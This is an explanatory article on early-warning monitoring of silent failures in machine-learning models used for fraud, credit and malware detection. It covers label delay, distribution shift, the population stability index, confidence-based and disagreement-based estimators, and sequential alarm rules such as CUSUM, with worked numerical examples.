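# Early-warning monitoring of silent failures in AI systems used for finance and security

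## What a silent failure is and why it goes unnoticed

Banks, card networks, investment firms and security companies leave many routine decisions to machine-learning models, which are programs that find patterns in past cases and use them to score new ones. A model may estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, that a borrower will default, or that a file is malicious. When such a model crashes, payments queue up, screens show errors and an engineer gets a call within minutes. In a silent failure, the system keeps answering every request on time and in the right format, but the answers have become wrong and no existing alert fires. Early-warning monitoring is the attempt to detect such failures before they cause losses. Its basic tool is the monitor, a separate check that raises an alarm when a running system appears to be failing.

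*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a lender that gradually moves into a new customer segment. Its credit model scores every application on time and every availability measure stays normal, but the scores fit the new customers less and less well. Engineers of large computer systems call a related condition grey failure, in which a component keeps running but does not work properly.

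Nobody knows how common silent failures are. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 publicly documented AI incidents and counted 19 as silent, meaning people discovered them only weeks to months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The incidents came from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and published post-mortems, so the count excludes failures that nobody discovered.

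### Two examples and their label delays

When a model scores a card payment for fraud, the outcome label later shows whether the model was right. This label is usually a fraud report or a chargeback (the reversal of a payment that the cardholder disputes). The time between a decision and its outcome label is the label delay. In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (2025), Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard put this delay at one to six months, because investigations, disputes and chargeback periods all take time.

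Some evidence comes sooner. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long compromised cards stayed open on a real system after the first fraud. The bank had blocked 1% of them within an hour, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days. A blocked card is a useful hint, but the frauds found early are the ones that are easy to notice, so an error rate based only on them will make the model look better than it is.

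The second example is a malware detector. If it blocks a harmless program, the user tends to complain, but if it passes a harmful one, there may be nothing to see until someone finds the infection. In *Towards more realistic evaluations*, Botacin and Gomes explain that labels come from human analysts and from sandboxes, which are isolated machines that run suspicious files under observation. Both have limited capacity, so files wait in queues, and attackers can exploit the delay. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) found that commercial scanners took about 19 days to detect most of the threats in its samples, and put the label delay for malware at ten days to more than two years.

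Organisations often learn of an intrusion from someone else. In the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, heard from an outside party in 34%, and heard from the attacker in 14%, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days when they were discovered, but the median for espionage was 122 days, and cases involving a stealthy backdoor called BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days. These figures include only intrusions that someone eventually found, and they are not limited to those that an AI detector missed.

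### What makes a sound model go wrong

Statisticians describe a model's task with P(X) and P(Y|X). X stands for the features of a case, such as a borrower's income or the permissions an app requests. P(X) is the mix of cases, and P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome Y for a case with features X.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Shelby's lender is an example if the new customers repay as earlier customers with the same features did. The model makes errors because its training data included few such people. A malware detector trained on ordinary office computers has the same problem at an engineering firm that uses many home-made tools, which are harmless but unlike anything in the detector's training data.

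Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. Amit Das and Suryadip Ghoshal, founders of the lending-software firm Think360.ai, note in the Hindustan Times (2026) that a cyclone or a poor monsoon can disrupt a lender's understanding of risk. A farmer's application may look the same as last year's even though the chance of repayment has dropped. In security, malware authors keep rewriting their programs, so features that once indicated a harmless app no longer do. *LAMDA* (2025) is a collection of more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, built to study that evolution.

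Researchers use the term "concept drift" loosely. Botacin and Gomes, like many security researchers, use it for the general decline of a detector as malware evolves, and *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, a study of financial systems, treats it as a synonym for any distribution shift. The narrower meaning, a change in P(Y|X), matters for monitoring. Solozobov (2026) explains in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that a change in P(X) shows immediately in the incoming data, whereas a change in P(Y|X) alone shows only in the outcome labels.

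A model can fail even when the world has not changed if there is a pipeline fault, meaning that the data reaching it are broken, stale or misread. For about three weeks in March and April 2022, the US credit bureau Equifax miscalculated credit scores and credit attributes, which lenders use in their own decisions. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026) that the errors affected around 4 million people. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, traced the inaccurate scores to "test code" on a live scoring server.

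A close parallel in security occurred in September 2024, when a bug at Microsoft left gaps in the event logs that customers' threat-detection tools rely on. Microsoft told customers that uptime had not suffered but that their ability to detect threats might have, according to the notice quoted in Stewart's *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that the bug appeared when engineers rolled out a fix for a different one, and that some of the data could not be recovered. A detector that receives an empty log raises no alerts, so its output looks the same as when there is no suspicious activity.

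Someone may also change the model without telling the people who depend on it. An analyst might alter a parameter in a live investment model without approval. Or a security team's alert-sorting assistant might run on an outside company's language model, which that company replaces overnight with a cheaper variant. Bajaj gives silent provider updates their own category. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) places them in a wider class of model-behaviour failures, alongside invented facts and lapses in following instructions. Pandey and Singh, who work for a vendor of gateways (software that routes requests to several model providers), found no case in that class documented well enough to enter in their catalogue. For now, the evidence on how often providers make such changes is mostly anecdotal.

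The last cause is attack. Solozobov notes that fraudsters change their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate payments. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) adds that they can concentrate on the kinds of transaction where labels arrive slowest. Malware authors design files to get past the detector. Some detectors also learn from labels they predicted themselves, and *Machine Learning (In) Security* warns that this opens the way to poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. These categories overlap, since a successful new fraud tactic is an attack that also causes concept drift.

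### Why uptime, response time and error codes miss it

Ordinary software monitoring measures the delivery of an answer. It records whether the server is up, how many milliseconds a reply took and which status code came back. When a fraud model mistakes a stolen card for a legitimate one, the reply takes the same few milliseconds as a correct score would, and the server still returns code 200, which marks a successful web request. All five causes can occur without changing any of these measurements.

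Pandey and Singh found a silent failure while stress-testing a gateway. Two processes serving the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the result back, and the second write erased the turn the first had added. The language model then replied from an incomplete history. Every request returned the success code 200, and response times, error rates and server health all stayed normal. The researchers noticed the problem only because they happened to be running a separate benchmark of conversational consistency, and its scores fell when traffic was heavy.

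*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST based on expert workshops and a literature review, distinguishes operational monitoring from functionality monitoring. Operational monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure, while functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended. A firm can do operational monitoring very well without monitoring functionality at all.

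Bajaj defines a failure as detectable if at least one of the measurements a firm has in place leaves the range it shows when the system is sound. Otherwise, the firm is blind to the failure. The blindness is incidental if some other measurement of the available signals would have revealed the failure, and structural if none could. Most of the model-drift and integration failures in Bajaj's collection involved incidental blindness, which a firm can remedy by installing a check that already exists. Concept drift that leaves the inputs looking the same is harder to address, because the blindness is structural until labels arrive.

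### Two kinds of error, and two kinds of delay

Both a model and its monitor can make mistakes, so the two kinds need separate names. A false positive is a harmless case that the model flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it passes. A false alarm is an alarm that the monitor raises when the model is working properly, and a missed failure is a model failure for which the monitor raises no alarm. The counts in the table are invented. They cover 100,000 card payments that go through one fraud model and 50 models that a bank monitors for a year.

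| | Payment is fraudulent, or model is failing | Payment is honest, or model is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud model flags the payment | 600 | 1,000 false positives |
| Fraud model passes the payment | 400 false negatives | 98,000 |
| Monitor raises an alarm about a model | 3 | 5 false alarms |
| Monitor raises no alarm | 1 missed failure | 41 |

Not everyone uses the term this way. Sethi and colleagues define "false alarm rate" as the fraud model's false positives divided by the frauds it catches, which here is 1,000/600, or about 1.7.

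The counts also show that a serious failure can have little effect on the headline figures. Suppose fraudsters find a new method and the model catches 300 frauds instead of 600. Its accuracy, the share of all payments it judges correctly, falls only from 98.6% to 98.3%. The number of flagged payments falls from 1,600 to 1,300, but it would also fall if there were less fraud.

False positives cost money too. Sethi and colleagues stress that false positives can rise silently for months while customers find their cards declined. In malware detection, Botacin and Gomes put the accepted false-positive level at around 1% or less, because people remove security software that blocks their legitimate programs.

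Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure to the first alarm. Lead time is how much earlier the alarm comes than the failure would otherwise have been noticed, so it means very little unless the comparison is given. If a fraud model starts failing on 1 March and the monitor raises an alarm on 1 April, the detection delay is 31 days. The lead time is 91 days if a chargeback review would have exposed the problem on 1 July, but only 14 days if an alert analyst would have spotted it on 15 April.

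### Outcomes that never arrive

Some labels never arrive. A lender that rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, and credit analysts call the attempt to fill the gap reject inference. The usual method extrapolates from accepted borrowers to rejected ones. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind this method in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) partly gets around the problem by using rejected applicants' credit reports to see how they handled other debts. This helps only with applicants who have other debts, and repayment of a different loan on different terms is an imperfect substitute for the missing label.

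If a credit model starts approving bad borrowers, defaults will eventually appear in the lender's own repayment records, where a monitor can detect them. Those records will never show that the model has started rejecting good borrowers, because rejected applicants have no loan to repay.

Payments have the same gap. If the bank declines everything its model flags, nobody there can split the 1,600 flagged payments in the table into 600 frauds and 1,000 mistakes. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated a fraud system that counts every blocked case as fraud and trains later models on those labels. Its operators would have believed their false-positive rate was 5%, when the rate on the true labels was much higher. That simulation assumes that the truth about approved payments eventually emerges. Dhama, who works at Mastercard, is less optimistic, and follows 10,000 frauds through an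 illustrative example. The network declines 4,000 of them, so their labels are lost. Another 2,000 go through and are never reported, 1,500 are reported too late for the next round of training, and about 200 of the remaining 2,500 are mislabelled. That leaves about 2,300 correctly labelled frauds and an apparent fraud rate of about 0.24%, when the true rate is 1%. Waiting longer would recover only the 1,500 late reports.

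### What language-model assistants and agents add

Banks and security teams now also use assistants built on large language models, and agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software. Their output is free text, so there is often no single outcome label to wait for. Rao and colleagues note that an agent given the same task twice may produce different results, which makes a real decline hard to tell from ordinary variation. Tool use also means that failures can occur between the model and the application even when both work properly. Pandey and Singh found a gateway bug that merged two tool instructions into one garbled instruction, while the gateway again returned code 200. The model usually belongs to an outside provider, which updates it on its own schedule. Participants in NIST's workshops complained about the pace of vendor releases and how little they could see inside third-party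 applications.

### Who needs to know

Openness about models, monitors and failures has three audiences. One is clients, such as borrowers, cardholders, investors and companies that buy a malware detector. They can rarely check a decision themselves, so they depend on the provider to tell them when it was wrong. Equifax publicly confirmed its 2022 fault in August, about four months after the faulty scoring ended.

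Staff who use the system, such as underwriters and fraud or security analysts, need to know when to distrust its scores. Das and Ghoshal argue in the Hindustan Times that a credit officer who is allowed to override the model but lacks the information or time to do so exercises no real oversight. They also say lenders should treat repeated overrides by experienced underwriters as evidence about the model, which means staff can provide warnings as well as receive them.

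Supervisors are the public authorities that oversee banks and other regulated firms, partly through operational resilience rules, which require important services to withstand disruption. They need enough detail about a firm's monitors, including their weaknesses, to judge whether the firm would notice a silent failure and could act on it. If the firm gave every client the same detail, it would also reach fraudsters.

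## Theory: what can be known about a model before outcomes arrive

While a firm waits for outcome labels, it has old cases with known outcomes, the features of new cases, and the model's scores for them. Whether this is enough to work out the model's current error rate depends on what has changed since the firm built the model.

Suppose a lender has two groups of borrowers. The safer group makes up 80% of its loans and has a 5% risk of default, and the riskier group makes up the other 20% and has a 20% risk. The lender should expect 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8% of its loans to default. The lender's model approved all of these loans, in effect predicting that each would be repaid. Every default is therefore an error, and the model's expected error rate on approved loans is also 8%.

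### Why no method works for every change

Suppose this quarter's applications and scores look exactly like last quarter's. Perhaps nothing has changed, or perhaps a factory that employs many of the riskier group is about to close and that group's default risk has risen to 35%. The true error rate is 8% in the first case and 11% in the second, but a monitor that uses only applications and scores must give the same estimate in both.

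In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general limit on estimating accuracy without labels. Even a firm that perfectly knows the old relation between features and outcomes, and the new mix of cases, can identify its model's accuracy only if its assumptions about the kind of change leave a single possible P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the features. A firm that knew the new P(Y|X) could also write down the best possible model for the new cases, so in general, measuring the old model's accuracy without labels is as hard as finding its ideal replacement. The theorem rules out a method that works for every model and every change, but methods can still do well on the changes that suit them.

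Covariate shift is one assumption that is strong enough, because it keeps P(Y|X) fixed. Another is label shift, in which an outcome becomes more or less common but the people with each outcome look the same as before. The two can give very different answers from the same data. Suppose the riskier group grows from 20% to 30% of the lender's loans. If an advertising campaign brought in more borrowers of the same kind, covariate shift is plausible. The riskier group then still defaults at 20% and the rest at 5%, so the overall default rate becomes 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%. Under label shift, the riskier group still makes up half of defaulters and about 17% of those who repay, so it can reach 30% of all loans only if about 39% of borrowers default.

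A method that is right under covariate shift will therefore be wrong under label shift, and vice versa, as Garg and colleagues show with a similar example. Researchers have found other workable assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), for instance, allows the outcomes and a few of the features to shift together. But the firm still has to choose an assumption, and it cannot fully check that assumption with unlabelled data.

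### The population stability index

The check that banks use most often only measures how far the mix of cases has moved. To compute the population stability index, an analyst sorts cases into bins, such as income bands or score ranges, and adds up over the bins:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the lender's mix moves from 80/20 to 50/50, the index is (0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5/0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.42. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change. Solozobov reports that financial firms typically treat values above 0.2 as significant.

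du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, point out that these thresholds ignore both the number of cases and the number of bins. With ten bins and only 100 new applications, chance alone produces an index of roughly 0.09 on average. If a bin is empty in one period and occupied in the other, the index is infinite. Ordinary significance tests have the opposite problem, because with enough data they react to trivial changes. In one of the review's examples, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test firmly rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable. The index for that change is about 0.0001.

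A more basic limitation is that the index doesn't take outcomes into account. When the riskier group grew from 20% to 30%, the index was 0.05 whether the default rate was 9.5% or 39%. A value that low counts as no substantial change.

The index also cannot separate a change in customers from a change in how a firm measures them. du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's file for marketing, which adds an enquiry to every record. The population now looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

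### Averaging the model's own probabilities

A confidence-based estimate comes closer to what the lender wants to know. The model already gives each loan a default probability. If these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 20% of the loans scored at 20% default, their average estimates the default rate. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) proved that averaging calibrated confidence gives an unbiased and consistent estimate of accuracy, which means the estimate is right on average and gets closer to the true accuracy as cases accumulate.

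For the invented lender, the index and the estimate behave as follows.

| What happens | Mix of borrowers | Stability index | Confidence-based estimate | True default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 80/20 | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| The riskier group grows to half of all loans | 50/50 | 0.42 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| The riskier group's default risk rises to 35% | 80/20 | 0 | 8% | 11% |

The estimate rises to the correct value if only the mix of borrowers changes. But if the riskier group's true risk rises while the mix stays the same, the model still assigns those borrowers a 20% risk, so the index is zero and the estimate stays at 8%.

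Kivimäki and colleagues derive a confidence interval from the Poisson binomial distribution, which describes how many events occur when each has its own probability. For 10,000 loans, the 95% interval would run from about 7.5% to 8.5%, far below the true rate of 11%. The interval does not help here because it accounts only for chance variation and assumes the probabilities are right.

The same approach can estimate each type of error as well as overall accuracy. If a fraud model gives a payment a 2% chance of fraud and passes it, that payment adds 0.02 to the expected number of false negatives. If the model gives a payment a 70% chance of fraud and flags it, that payment adds 0.3 to the expected number of false positives. Summing over all payments gives the expected number of each type of correct and incorrect decision. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*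 (2026) also calibrates each class separately, so that a rare class gets its own correction.

Calibration can fail even under pure covariate shift. For example, a model might give a 10% risk of default to both teachers, whose true risk is 5%, and seasonal workers, whose true risk is 15%. With equal numbers of each, the score is calibrated. If seasonal workers come to make up three quarters of the people with that score, the default rate among them all rises to 12.5%, although neither group's risk has changed.

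Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, designed a method to correct performance estimates when the mix of cases changes. They train a second model to tell old cases from new ones, and use its output to give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. They then recalibrate the original model's probabilities on the weighted old cases, whose outcomes they know. For measures such as accuracy, they prove that the estimate's error cannot exceed the remaining calibration error. Both the method and the proof assume that P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs, stays the same. On US census data, across 959 combinations of dataset and model, the method estimated performance better than every other method they tested. Three of the four researchers worked at NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software.

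Garg and colleagues also offer a practical estimator. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the model's known error rate, then use the share of new cases below that threshold as the estimated error rate on the new data. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and language benchmarks, but their theorem implies that this estimator must fail for some kinds of change.

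All of these estimates are least reliable under concept drift, which is when the lender most needs them. Solozobov notes that drift typically causes confidence-based estimates to overstate a model's performance. Regular recalibration on fresh outcomes limits this error, but those outcomes arrive late. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which uses the same averaging to monitor safety classifiers, states that calibration is only an assumption between refits.

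### Disagreement between models

Another approach tries only to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, without estimating the error rate. Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to agree on cases like those in the training data and to diverge on unfamiliar ones. If their disagreement rises, the deployed model is probably handling cases for which its training data provide little evidence.

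Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this into an algorithm called D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. It has three steps:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer is a probability distribution over many possible layers. The average prediction serves as the working model, and samples from the distribution serve as alternative models.
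2. Draw a batch of old cases that the training did not use. Sample 5,000 sets of alternative predictions, measure how often each differs from the working model, and record the highest disagreement rate. Repeat this 1,000 times to find out what is normal.
3. After deployment, compute the highest disagreement rate on a batch of new cases of the same size. Raise an alarm if it falls in the top 10% of the normal values, or in whatever share α the user has chosen.

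The second and third steps need no labels, and the firm does not have to keep its training data at hand, which can help with privacy rules. If nothing has changed, α is the chance of a false alarm on each batch, so a daily check with α = 10% would raise one about every ten days.

With enough data, an idealised version of D3M provably keeps false alarms close to α and catches harmful shifts with high probability. The proof covers tasks with two possible outcomes, and assumes that only the inputs change and that each case has one fixed correct answer. The last assumption suits malware detection better than lending, since one borrower may repay while another with an identical application defaults. The idealised version also searches every model that fits the old data well, whereas the real one samples a few thousand and may miss the ones that matter.

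Under these conditions, the number of new cases needed to detect a harmful shift grows in proportion to 1/(ξ − 2ε)². Here ξ measures how much more the alternative models can disagree with the working model on new cases than on old ones, and ε is the working model's original error rate. Detection therefore takes fewer cases when the shift is severe and more when the working model was inaccurate to begin with. If the alternative models can disagree with the working model as much on old cases as on new ones, D3M detects a harmful shift only about as often as it raises false alarms, no matter how many cases it checks.

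Much of the testing used hospital data. In one test, the researchers trained a heart-disease model on patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then tested it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, where it performed worse. D3M raised an alarm on 38% of batches of ten patients, 25% of batches of 20 and 69% of batches of 50, with wide variation between runs. It raised an alarm on 99% of batches of 200. It did better on tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data, raising an alarm on 89% of batches of ten.

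The largest test of D3M used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals and a model that predicted death within 14 days. The model's performance barely fell over the years, and D3M correctly raised few alarms. The researchers also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, then mixed in growing numbers of patients over 85. Performance dropped sharply, and both D3M and the rival methods detected the drop.

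These detection rates are probably higher than D3M would achieve in practice. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well they detected the deterioration, and they counted only the runs in which false alarms on unchanged data stayed below 10%. A bank could check its false alarms in advance, but before the first failure it would have no examples of deterioration to use for tuning the settings. None of the tests used financial or security data.

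D3M would also miss the factory closure. The applications are the same, so the alternative models disagree exactly as much as before.

### Real change or broken data

The discussion so far has assumed that the model's input features are correct. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) covers cases where they may be wrong. Its main example is a model that a music-streaming service uses to predict which subscribers will not renew. One week, recorded listening activity falls. Users may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a table join, the step that matches users to their listening records, may have failed for some users and filled in zeros. In that case, those users are listening as much as ever and are no more likely to leave.

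The invented lender could face the same problem. If a failed join wrongly records three in eight of its safer borrowers as riskier, the recorded mix becomes 50/50. The index is again 0.42 and the confidence-based estimate 12.5%, but the true default rate is still 8%.

Importance weighting and optimal transport, two standard ways of estimating performance without new labels, resolve the puzzle in opposite ways. Importance weighting adjusts the weight of each old case according to how much more or less common such cases have become. The lender would weight its old safer borrowers by 0.5/0.8 and its old riskier borrowers by 0.5/0.2, and get 12.5%. Optimal transport pairs new cases with old ones so that the total change in features is as small as possible, then gives each new case the outcome of its match. This treats the new cases as the same population with altered records, so the lender would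 get 8%.

Leest and colleagues tested both on the streaming data, with simulated changes. They measured the error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's warnings that are correct with the share of departing subscribers the model identifies.

| Cause of the fall in recorded activity | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
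| Users are really less active | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| The join fails for half of the records | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Importance weighting works well when users are truly inactive, and optimal transport works well when the zeros are recording errors. Each does worse than assuming no change when the other cause is responsible. When both causes are present, importance weighting counts users with false zeros as inactive and overestimates how many will leave, while optimal transport treats real inactivity as a recording error and underestimates how many will leave. Reusing the old score would have been more accurate than either method.

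The researchers propose getting evidence about the pipeline from the pipeline itself. Its logs can record whether each join succeeded, how old a stored table was, and which version of the code ran. An engineer can then reproduce the fault on old cases with known outcomes, for example by blanking the same share of activity counts. The engineer weights those cases to match the current population, using only features the fault did not affect, and measures the model's performance. The same test shows which faults are worth repairing. In one simulated week, a join failed for a substantial share of users, but fixing it would have helped little, and a changed payment-type mapping did more harm.

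On loans from the US platform LendingClub, with simulated missing data, this combined method estimated accuracy with an average error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for importance weighting and 6.7 for assuming no change. It had no advantage for the F1 score, where its average error was 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 for assuming no change.

These experiments were also easier than real life, since the researchers had introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed that the engineer had identified them correctly. In the eighth week of the streaming example, the combined method missed a sharp drop in the model's performance. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled from the week before, for reasons the researchers could not establish. The drop occurred even without the simulated faults, and its cause would not have appeared in any pipeline log.

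### What still needs labelled cases

A firm can detect covariate shift without labels for the new cases. It can also estimate the shift's effect by reweighting old cases, provided that the new cases resemble at least some of them. A lender that has never lent to students has no old student loans to reweight. The firm can also detect pipeline faults if it keeps the right logs. An unannounced change to the model itself may be the easiest to catch, because the firm can run a fixed set of old cases through the model every day and compare the answers with earlier ones.

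Without outcomes, a monitor cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Solozobov injected several kinds of drift into a public dataset of about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of label-free checks detected every instance of covariate shift and mixed drift, but none of the concept drift that left the features unchanged. Mixed drift may trigger an alarm, but the alarm does not show how much the model's performance has worsened. If a recession brings in different applicants and also makes each of them riskier, a monitor that assumes covariate shift will account only for the change in applicants. Learned error predictors, which are trained on a model's past failures, can do better if the next failure resembles an earlier one.

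For everything else, the firm needs outcomes for a sample of recent cases. A bank can phone cardholders about some of their payments, and a security company can have analysts examine some of the files. The sample has to be random and include cases the model blocked, since the labels that arrive by themselves are skewed. A lender has fewer options because nobody can find out today whether a new loan will default next year, but it can use missed early instalments as a partial substitute.

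The hypothetical lender would need outcomes for only about 560 randomly chosen loans to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the default rate from 8% to 11%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Sequential alarms, which repeat the test as each outcome arrives, can often work with fewer. If the lender sampled only the riskier group, where the rate has risen from 20% to 35%, about 50 loans would be enough, but it would have to suspect that group already.

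## Theory: how fast a warning can come and when it is worth its cost

When outcomes or other daily figures arrive, a firm has to decide how bad they must look before it raises an alarm. One simple rule is to run a significance test every morning and raise an alarm whenever the p-value is below the usual 5%. If the model is sound and each test uses only that day's data, the chance of a false alarm is 5% a day. The chance of at least one within two weeks is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%, and a year of daily testing produces about 18 false alarms on average.

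Pooling all the data since launch slows the problem but does not remove it. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* cites a 1969 calculation by Armitage and colleagues for a test at the 5% significance level, repeated as data accumulate. The chance of at least one false positive is 14.2% after five tests, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000, and it continues to rise towards 100%. This happens because a sound model's average error fluctuates around its true value, and each test is another chance to observe an extreme fluctuation.

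Medical statisticians limit the risk of false alarms from repeated looks at the data by setting a stricter threshold for each look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall risk at 5%. Unlike a clinical trial, a deployed model usually has no planned end. A firm could divide its 5% among an endless series of looks by giving each a smaller share than the last, but Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) found in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that this makes the test much less able to detect real failures.

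### The cumulative-sum rule

The cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small pieces of bad news until they amount to an alarm:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here x_t is the latest reading, k is a reference value slightly worse than normal, and S is a running sum that starts at zero. Readings above k raise S and readings below k lower it. S cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good readings does not offset the bad readings from a later failure.

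Suppose a bank counts the daily calls from customers whose genuine payments were declined by its fraud model. The count averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the bank wants to detect a rise to 110. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives the best reference value, k, as halfway between the normal level and the level to be detected, so k is 105. The bank sets h at 40. In this invented example, the model starts failing on day 6.

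| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls, x_t | 102 | 94 | 109 | 97 | 104 | 113 | 108 | 119 | 106 | 115 | 112 |
| Sum, S_t | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 25 | 26 | 36 | 43 |

The alarm comes on day 11. The Shewhart chart, an older method that tests each reading separately, would have raised no alarm in this series with its usual limit of three standard deviations, or 130 calls.

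### The price of fewer false alarms

If the bank had set h at 30, the alarm would have come on day 10, but a lower threshold also produces more false alarms. The next table gives approximate averages for this example, assuming that daily counts are independent and follow a normal distribution.

| Threshold h | Days until a false alarm, if the model stays sound | Days to an alarm after calls rise to 110 |
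|---|---|---|
| 30 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 40 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 930 | 10.4 |

Statisticians call the middle column the average run length to false alarm. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate, α. They often measure delay by its worst case, which is the average detection delay when the failure starts at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable readings.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives the classical result linking false alarms to delay. When the false-alarm rate α is low, no rule can have a worst-case delay much shorter than |ln α| / D readings, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence of the failure in each reading. For a shift in the mean of a normal distribution, D is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the cumulative-sum rule approaches this limit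 as false alarms become rarer. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, calls this the first optimality result for the worst-case version of the problem.

In the bank's example, D is 0.5, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about ln 10 / 0.5, or 4.6 days, to the delay. If the failure added only five calls a day, D would be 0.125 and the same improvement would add about 18 days. Making false alarms rarer therefore adds fairly little delay when the failure is large and much more when it is small. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to notice on a plot of the readings. The shift occurs at reading 500, and with a threshold of 2 the rule detects it 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner, but it raises a false alarm at reading 112.

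The basic theory assumes independent readings and known distributions before and after the failure. Real call volumes rise on Mondays and after holidays, so a bank would have to adjust for these patterns before applying the theory. The delay is measured only from when the readings start to reflect the failure. If x_t were the number of chargebacks, the bank would have to add the label delay of one to six months.

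### Bounds that hold at every moment

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the analyst computes it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however long the series runs. The analyst can check it after every case and stop at any time, but each interval is wider than an ordinary one computed from the same data.

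Podkopaev and Ramdas use this idea to track a deployed model's error:

1. Measure the model's error on old labelled cases and compute an upper bound, U, on its original error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, ε, for how much extra error is acceptable.
3. As new labels arrive, compute a lower bound, L_t, on the live error rate from a confidence sequence.
4. Raise an alarm when L_t exceeds U + ε.

For example, a lender's model might have an error rate of 8% on old loans, with an upper bound of 9%. If the tolerance is two percentage points, an alarm requires the lower bound on the live error rate to be above 11%. An observed live error rate of 13% would not trigger an alarm if its lower bound were 10.5%.

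If the two bounds each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The proof allows any pattern of change in the data, including concept drift. It requires the cases to be independent and the error measure to have a fixed range, which rules out unlimited financial losses. In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a digit-recognition model clean images and several kinds of distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, and the method distinguished this from the harmless distortions.

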